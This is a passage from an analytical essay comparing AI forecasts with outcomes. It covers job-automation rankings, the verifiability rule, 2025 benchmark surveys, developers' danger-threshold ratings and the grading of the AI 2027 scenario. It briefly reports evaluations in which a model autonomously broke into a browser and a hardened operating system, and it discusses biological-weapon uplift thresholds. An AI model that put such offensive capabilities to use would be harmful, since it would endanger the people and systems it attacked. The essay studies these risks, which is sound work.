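| Taxi drivers | 89% | Frey and Osborne noted that driverless vehicles were mostly in harbours, mines and warehouses |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | Same as for taxi drivers |
| Computer programmers | 48% | Erdil placed software engineering early |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | AI had not matched an untrained bilingual person by early 2023 |
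| Travel agents | 9.9% | Frey and Osborne now expected the job to vanish |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Erdil placed the abstract reasoning early |
| Application developers | 4.2% | Erdil placed software engineering early |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | Erdil placed novels early |

The ranking did worst on creative work with computers and symbols. Frey and Osborne had partly predicted this. They wrote in 2013 that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable" and anticipated algorithms that learn to program from large collections of code. Yet their model gave application developers a 4.2% probability of computerisation. It had no rating for how much training data existed or how easily a computer could check the work, so it couldn't reflect their argument about code.

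The first estimates for language models reversed Frey and Osborne's finding that better-paid and better-educated workers were the safest. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues, at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI could automate some tasks in 80% of jobs, and at least half the work in about 20%. The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn’t Coming for Everyone’s Job After All* reports that white-collar professionals were the most exposed. But Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do an entire occupation, while Eloundou and colleagues looked at the tasks within it. Both estimates could be right, since AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without being able to replace the lawyer.

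Even these later estimates became partly outdated. Erdil criticised Eloundou and colleagues for treating a need for scientific skill as a sign that a task would resist automation by language models. He thought scientific reasoning should be among the skills more exposed to automation, because evolution had done so little to refine it. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 support his view for mathematics. They are weaker evidence about laboratory science, where progress also depends on experiments.

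Frey and Osborne revisited their 2013 forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, completed in 2023. They had expected creative, social and unstructured manual work to remain safe from automation unless there were major leaps, but they acknowledged that chatbots could now do many things that used to require human social intelligence. For social tasks, they now drew the line between remote and in-person work. They thought a machine might replace a call-centre operator, but that people would still handle long-standing relationships that depend on meeting in person. This change moved travel agents, who had been given a less than 10% chance of automation in 2013, onto a list of jobs likely to disappear.

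Frey and Osborne changed their view of creativity less. They argued that AI recombines existing styles but couldn't have produced something like Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, the urinal he exhibited as art, because nobody could have specified the goal in advance. They also thought that language models might be close to their upper limit, but the mathematics results of 2025 and 2026 count against that. The argument about goals has held up better, because a mathematical proof has a clear goal. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had treated the need for creativity as a barrier to automating the work of both mathematicians and writers. Proofs turned out to be easier for AI than you would expect from the originality they require, perhaps because computers can check them.

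### Capabilities and lost jobs

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace, though readers have often taken the 47% as a forecast of unemployment. The number of jobs replaced would depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance as well as technology. Counting the truck drivers still at work therefore can't show whether Frey and Osborne were right about driverless trucks.

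Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but still face resistance. They also point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. In both cases, a forecast based on employment or finished products would put the capability's arrival too late.

Jobs can also disappear without a machine learning to do them. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, whose work became unnecessary because of electric lighting, not because someone built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp-post. Amazon made navigation easier for its warehouse robots by putting stickers on the floor. A forecast based only on whether machines could copy the worker's movements would have been wrong in both cases.

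Early evidence on employment was mixed. The Bulwark contrasts the alarming exposure estimates of 2023 with a study of AI's actual effects on European workers, which it presents as more reassuring. Wages may also change before jobs disappear. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey and Osborne expected creative jobs to be less prone to automation, but thought creative professionals might face more competition and lower pay as AI made content easier to produce.

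### Tasks whose results are easy to check

Newer forecasts put more weight on whether a machine's work is easy to check, because of how developers train recent models. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, which mostly teaches it to imitate people. As Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, developers then turn it into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems. This training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts, so developers need a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

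Suppose a training run needs a million graded attempts. If a program can check each one in two seconds, 1,000 copies of it will finish in just over half an hour. An expert who spends ten minutes on each would need about 83 years of full-time work. Fast checking also lets the model learn from successes that no human has demonstrated, so it can become better than the people whose work it first imitated.

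In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei stated this as a rule. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By his definition, a task is highly verifiable if:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality
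- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, and not only pass or fail them

Sudoku is hard to solve but trivial to check. The claim that a diet of bison and broccoli improves health is easy to make but would take years to test. People can make a task easier to check by first writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It works on problems that meet all five conditions, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind "in the next few years".

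In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that someone forecasting the effect of computers on jobs in the 1980s should have asked whether a person could specify a task step by step, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI trained against an objective, the better question is whether the machine can practise the task. To do so, it must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for good ones.

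Frey and Osborne's study contains an early version of this idea. Erdil quotes a passage from it that describes computers as productive when "the criteria for success are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". He treats the passage as a failed prediction because it also says that programmers must write explicit rules for every situation, which deep learning made unnecessary. That is a little unfair, since the study argues at length that machine learning was already freeing computers from such rules. The part about evaluation was sound, but none of the nine ratings in the model measured how readily success could be evaluated.

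Much of Wei's evidence predates the rule. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because most solved benchmarks would be easy to verify even if verifiability had no effect on progress. A fair test would need tasks chosen without regard to how easy they are to check.

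The 2016 survey comes closer to that, but its results only partly fit the rule. AI could answer open-ended questions in 2022, three years before it matched the best Putnam entrants, although proofs are much easier to check than essays. Language models had learned to write by imitating huge amounts of text. The Angry Birds task was also easy to verify, since the game keeps score, but AI had not managed it by early 2023, perhaps because the labs weren't interested. The rule fits the results better from about 2024, when reinforcement learning became central to training reasoning models. The Putnam result and the research-level proofs came after Wei's post and agree with it.

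The rule may therefore last only as long as the training method behind it. Erdil describes how economists in the 2010s saw AI as a cheap way to make predictions, because the systems of the time did that well, and were then surprised by systems that generate text and images. A method that learned as efficiently as people do from a few slow, ambiguous results would make verifiability much less important. A forecaster who relies on the rule also assumes that no such method is coming soon.

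### Where the rules disagree

The table applies each rule to seven kinds of work. Some entries extend a rule to work that its author didn't discuss.

| Work | Erdil's version of Moravec | Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Early | Late | Early |
| Writing software | Early | Middling or late | Early, if there are good tests |
| Writing novels | Early | Late | Late |
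| Senior management | Early in part | Late | Late |
| Repairing watches | Late | Early | Late, because practice is slow |
| Open-ended research | Early, for the abstract parts | Late | Late |
| Persuading people | Unclear | Late | Depends on the measure |

AI progress in mathematics and software is evidence against Frey and Osborne's ranking, at least as a guide to individual tasks. It can't be used to decide whether Erdil or Wei has the better explanation, because both of their rules predict early progress in these fields. Novel writing, management and open-ended research are a better test, because Erdil expected AI to learn them early, while Wei's verifiability rule implies that they will lag.

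Kapoor and colleagues favour the second view. They see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of AI on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They also warn that most attempts to measure how close AI is to automating AI research use verifiable tasks, which could make automation look closer than it is.

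The essay announces a new research organisation and doesn't measure the gap. Measuring it would be difficult because the tasks on one side are hard to score easily and reliably. To show that the gap is growing, someone would have to give similar open-ended tasks to successive models and have experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which would be a start. Erdil could also reply that research comes late only because good data on it is scarce. He had mentioned this problem and expected developers to overcome it.

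The rules are least helpful on persuasion. Frey and Osborne put it late and included it among their nine ratings, but they gave telemarketers a 99% probability of being automated, reasoning that such work doesn't necessarily require much social intelligence. Erdil's reasoning about communication might suggest that persuasion comes early, but he doesn't list it. Under the verifiability rule, the timing depends on the kind of persuasion. A company can count within minutes how many customers bought something after reading a message, and by 2023 Frey and Osborne were describing software that finds the phrases most likely to close a sale. It is slower and harder to tell whether a conversation changed someone's political views and whether the change lasted six months. The rule therefore suggests that AI will become good at getting people to click or buy before it becomes good at changing their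 beliefs.

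## Forecasts for 2025: benchmarks and danger levels

Erdil's and Wei's rules rank kinds of work but don't give numbers to check on a particular date. In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked people for numerical forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025 in machine-learning research, programming, hacking, computer use and mathematics. Respondents also forecast AI companies' revenue, public concern about technology, and whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Because largely the same people answered about the same date, differences in accuracy between domains are easier to interpret than in the older collections, where the forecasters and horizons also varied.

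### Who took part

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers found them through their own networks, a mailing list and X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

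People with these views are common in AI safety, but they are not representative of experts in general. Epoch AI thinks they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. So where this group underestimated progress, most other people would probably have underestimated it by more.

In December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much better results in mathematics and programming than any before it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 after. The published medians combine the two groups, even though they had different information.

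### Forecasts and results

The table shows the best score at the time of the forecasts (including o3's, where it had one), the median forecast and the result. The last column divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a figure above 1 means respondents underestimated the gain.

| Measure | What it covers | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
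| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, at an annual rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

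On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The forecast was very close to the actual result, though that result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks two other models available by the end of the year might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

The FrontierMath forecast was even more accurate, but partly by accident. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Combining the two groups gave a forecast within a point of the result. The starting score is also uncertain, because the 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, while Epoch AI, which built the test and judged the final result, measured o3 at about 18.7%.

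### Why respondents misjudged some domains

Respondents overestimated progress only in programming. Some argued that reasoning models suited the SWE-bench problems, and others that AI companies were working hard to improve their scores on such a popular test. Epoch AI still finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't end up closer to 90%. The models it had tested solved 87% of the problems between them, but no single model solved that many. The starting score, o3's 71.7%, may also have misled respondents. o3 had five attempts at each problem, so the organisers didn't count its score, and the best score they accepted that December was 62%.

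The forecast for hacking was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents had written and found two likely causes. Some respondents thought the test was hard and did not extend its past trend. Many also thought a high score would look alarming and bring scrutiny, so companies would avoid reporting one. The second mistake was about companies' behaviour rather than the technology, much like O'Hanlon's misjudgments of how armies would respond to new equipment.

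The organisers contributed to the error by giving respondents an outdated top score of 35% on Cybench. They did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their forecast would have been 72%, still 10 points too low.

An AI can do many of the OSWorld tasks without using the graphical interface. People who expected slow progress had thought the tasks depended on interpreting images of the screen, which language models did poorly. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret than the others because the test's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The final score of 72.6% is slightly above the 72.4% achieved by computer science students, but the students did the original tasks, so the score doesn't quite show that AI had caught up with them.

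The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The starting figure was again out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, which earned nearly all of the total, had a combined revenue rate of about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would bring the corrected figure to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew about 4.8 times.

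By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. Wise had found that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and that was broadly true here too. Epoch AI attributes this to benchmarks having more good data to extrapolate from.

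Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. For each question, between 111 and 149 people gave a range that they were 80% confident would contain the result. The result fell within about 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench, 70% of those for Cybench, and only 58% of those for revenue.

A much smaller group answered the same questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows combined forecasts of 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld, both closer to the actual results than the AI Digest's medians, and 89.3% for SWE-bench, which was slightly worse. The revenue forecast was $16.3 billion, almost the same error as the AI Digest's. With only 8 to 12 forecasters per question, the better results could be luck, but the shared error suggests that the AI Digest's audience was not unusual in misjudging revenue.

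### Did they know which domain would advance most?

The organisers asked respondents to predict scores on one date rather than when AI would reach milestones, so the survey tests predictions of order only indirectly. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, respondents expected AI to score highest on SWE-bench, followed by Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. The actual order differed only in that Cybench finished about one percentage point above SWE-bench, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. But the scores were already in the predicted order at the end of 2024, so someone who assumed no change in 2025 would have ordered the benchmarks equally well.

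It is harder to predict which scores will rise most. Respondents expected the largest gain from the table's starting scores on OSWorld, followed by Cybench, SWE-bench and FrontierMath. The actual order differed only in that FrontierMath gained more than SWE-bench, so the rank correlation is again 0.8. However, the best scores when the survey opened, before o3, were 55% on SWE-bench and 2% on FrontierMath. If gains are measured from those scores, the correlation is zero. Four tests are too few to establish much either way, but anyone who wants to claim that forecasters foresaw the order of progress should choose the starting scores before looking at the results.

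The benchmark results are also little help in judging longer-range forecasts. The AI Futures Project remarks that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, on average, than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers, because they disagree about how much the scores matter.

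### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings

Since December 2023 OpenAI has had a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework. Under the original version, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before taking safeguards into account. A model rated high or critical was supposed to have safeguards before release. These two levels are *danger thresholds*, capability levels at which a developer's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The AI Digest asked whether each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

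| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Did it rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

The ratings rose in all three areas that the organisers could score, including the one where respondents thought a rise was least likely. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so that question could not be scored. The forecasts for the other three have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

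That verdict depends heavily on the weapons question, which the organisers at first expected to throw out. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its broad weapons category with one for biological and chemical capabilities, and in May Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they could no longer settle the question. They later counted it as a yes. The other two questions alone give a good Brier score of 0.14. Eli Lifland, who made these decisions for the organisers, had also entered his own forecasts, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

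Counting the question as a yes is defensible, because the old and new definitions overlap. Under the old one, a model was high-risk if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a known one. The new High level likewise covers help for novices with known threats. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and as far as Epoch AI knows, that was correct. But respondents also didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with known threats, which GPT-5.2 seems to have done by the end of 2025.

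The probabilities also don't show which danger was expected first, because the questions used different levels. The autonomy and cybersecurity questions were about reaching Medium, which is below any danger threshold, while the other two were about reaching High. OpenAI's models reached Medium in both autonomy and cybersecurity before April 2025, within about three months of the survey's close. A planner who ranked the dangers by these probabilities would have prepared for autonomy (65%) before weapons (30%). But biology crossed its danger threshold by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI still rated its newest model below High for AI self-improvement, the category nearest to autonomy in the revised framework.

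### Virologists' tests and laboratory work

Biologists might have judged the biological risk better than the AI Digest's respondents, who were mostly young AI professionals. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, put similar questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if AI gained certain abilities. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

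The test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Each describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on the same questions.

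Most participants in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to outperform the best of five teams of virologists only after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, some months after the survey. Most participants were therefore wrong about the timing by at least five years.

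This kind of error may come more from not knowing what AI can already do than from misjudging how fast it will improve. The machine-learning researchers in the 2022 survey made a similar mistake about poker, which AI had already mastered. An easy remedy would be to test current models and show participants the results before asking for forecasts. The institute ran such a test, but only after collecting the forecasts.

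Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about work in an actual laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in building a virus, with very little instruction. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known.

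| Group | Succeed with internet only | Succeed with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. But the forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes with AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off.

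In these two studies, which cover the same field and nearly the same months, experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test about laboratory problems and overestimated how much it would help beginners solve such problems by hand. A forecast that "AI will reach expert level in virology" could therefore be years too late if the forecaster meant the written test, or years too early if they meant helping beginners with hands-on work.

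The laboratory result also makes it less clear that the AI Digest's respondents were wrong to give the weapons rating only a 30% chance of rising. They doubted that models would give novices much practical help, and in mid-2025 the models apparently didn't. OpenAI raised the rating anyway, and may have been right to, since GPT-5.2 was newer than the models in the trial and a company has good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. To forecast the rating, respondents had to predict how cautious OpenAI would be as well as what the models could do.

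### Danger thresholds that developers reported crossing

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a *system card*, a report on safety tests, when they release a major model. The table lists their judgments from 2025 and 2026 about danger thresholds. Anthropic uses *CB-1* for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its higher level, *CB-2*, is for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of either kind.

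| Date | Developer and model | Area | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological | Stricter "ASL-3" protections activated |
| By December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Biological and chemical | High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity | First model treated as High |
| February 2026 or later | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Chemical and biological | CB-1 probably crossed |
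| Mid-2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Chemical and biological | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra (before release) | Cybersecurity | Critical could not be ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra (before release) | Cybersecurity | Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Chemical and biological | CB-1; CB-2 judged not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
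| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Harmful manipulation | Inconclusive |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical | High, not Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | Below High |

OpenAI gave its August warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also gives the date of the first High rating in cybersecurity. The September ratings for biology and self-improvement are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The judgments on Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and those on Opus 5 from an earlier Anthropic card. Three entries come from secondary sources: Epoch AI for GPT-5.2, the online reference article *Bioweapons* for Opus 4, and *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's card, for Mythos Preview.

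On OpenAI's scale, biology reached High first and cybersecurity followed in February 2026, while self-improvement had not reached it by September. Cybersecurity was then the first to reach Critical, the higher threshold. Giving each area a single date for "dangerous capability" would hide this change in order.

The order also depends on how each company defines its danger levels. OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, since both concern help for people with little training. The next levels differ more, because OpenAI's Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, whereas CB-2 requires a model to replace scarce expert talent. A model that made experts much faster without replacing them might therefore count as Critical at OpenAI but not as CB-2 at Anthropic. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 part of its strongest release so far in cybersecurity,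 but it reports its cybersecurity tests in a separate chapter from the tests it runs under its main policy on catastrophic risk, so a leap in hacking ability would be less likely to be reported as a crossed threshold at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

Even within one company, whether a model reaches a danger level depends more on judgment than on a test score. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it rated the model below High in biology, although o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on their own test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treats a score of 31% on that test, roughly what the top fifth of experts achieve, as one sign of High capability. o3 had already scored 43.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and exceeded the expected mark on three of four such tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI calls the resulting High rating precautionary and says that further laboratory studies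 might change it.

More direct evidence supports the Critical rating in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's permissions.

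Yet Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had to decide whether a few successes were enough to show that the model could attack "many" systems. Another company could have waited for stronger evidence, or might have declared the threshold crossed as a precaution in August, when OpenAI first said that it couldn't rule this out.

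MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* criticizes Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It urges the company to develop new tests with outside groups, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Anthropic had revised its policy in February to put less weight on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. A forecast made today about when a company will declare a threshold crossed may therefore have no declaration to be checked against, as happened with the forecast about persuasion.

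## AI 2027 and Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

The respondents to the AI Digest's survey forecast each test separately, whereas a scenario also predicts an order, because each advance in it helps to cause the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how an invented American company, OpenBrain, might get from unreliable AI agents to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, made a simpler set of forecasts, with an easier and a harder test in each of five domains. The forecasters have since graded their own predictions and found that AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted and faster than Cotra predicted.

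### The sequence in AI 2027

The table gives the main steps. *Algorithmic progress* means finding better ways to build AI, as opposed to using more computing power.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents order food and add up spreadsheets, but often fail; coding agents start to work like employees |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is very good at helping with AI research, and also a good hacker |
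| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers and triples the pace of algorithmic progress |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder and quadruples the pace |
| Later in 2027 | AI overtakes human researchers and becomes superintelligent |

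Kokotajlo and colleagues expect coding to come early because companies want AI that speeds up their own research, have a lot of code to train it on, and can easily check the results. They expect research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, to come later because feedback is slower and data scarcer. Their reasoning is close to Wei's rule that AI learns verifiable tasks first.

### How the authors measured the pace

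The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measured quantity a *pace multiplier*. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity moved as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI took until October. The rise took about six months instead of two or three, so the multiplier is a little under 0.5. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gives it as 0.44 in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

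| Measure | Scenario | What happened in 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Slow |
| Leading company's revenue, at an annual rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly fast |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
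| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Rises from its level in April 2025 | Ended the year near the level where the scenario had started | 0.17 |

The length of coding task that AI could complete was on pace with AI 2027's corrected forecast but about a third behind its original, faulty graph.

The lowest multiplier is misleading. Kokotajlo explains, also in a comment on Second Thoughts, that the research speed-up grew at roughly the predicted rate but from a lower starting point. AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Suppose a forecast rises from 10 to 20 in a year while the real quantity rises from 1 to 11. The quantity has grown as much as predicted, but its multiplier is only 0.1 because 11 is a tenth of the way from 10 to 20.

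The AI Futures Project averaged the multipliers within each category and then across categories, which gave an overall figure between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. It reports this as roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The project preferred the lower figure because it was less interested in computing power than in what AI could do with it. That is reasonable, but the 65% partly reflects a choice about which kinds of progress matter.

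AI 2027's authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and coding agents started to work with less supervision. AI 2027 clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage. It had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months.

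These verdicts are compatible with a pace of 65% because the descriptions are loose. "Impressive but unreliable" could describe AI agents for several years, so the prediction would still look correct if progress were much slower than forecast. Some of the other predictions were easy to get right. The authors admit, for example, that their account of how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when they published it.

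### The grading for 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, since the project left the mid-2025 benchmark predictions out of the new grading, including a very inaccurate one for SWE-bench. But the pace had also really increased. By the spring, revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast, and Lifland thought valuations had roughly caught up with it.

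AI 2027 describes early 2026 in a section titled "Coding Automation", which its authors have called very on-point. The scenario's benchmark forecasts were also close. Its fictional model, Agent-1, scores 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench in early 2026, not far above the best real scores that the AI Digest recorded at the end of 2025.

The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China's government nationalises AI research and starts to merge its companies' efforts, but the authors saw no sign of this. The research speed-up still lagged, but their largest error was in how many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. They wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. The AI Digest's respondents had made the same mistake with a similar poll.

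### A slow clock or a different order

If everything in *AI 2027* had happened at 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario would be wrong only about timing. Kokotajlo and his coauthors treat the average pace this way, using it to stretch the scenario's dates. In February, this put the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027. Their own forecasts have also changed mostly in date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

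Uneven multipliers can also change the order. A milestone forecast to take *w* months, in a field moving at *p* times the forecast pace, arrives after *w*/*p* months. Suppose one milestone was forecast to take 10 months and its field moves at 0.44 times the forecast pace, while another was forecast to take 20 months and its field moves at 1.1 times. The first arrives after about 23 months and the second after about 18, which reverses their order. At these paces, the original order holds only if the second milestone's forecast wait was more than 2.5 times the first's.

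The main steps of *AI 2027* are hard to reorder because later steps depend on earlier ones. If coding agents arrive late, so will the superhuman coders built with their help. Abilities that appear as side effects could more easily arrive earlier or later, and the most important of these in the scenario is hacking.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), an independent project that follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario, matches this capability to the scenario's Agent-2 and concludes that it arrived about a year early. The tracker's author sees a pattern of risks arriving before the general capabilities that were supposed to produce them.

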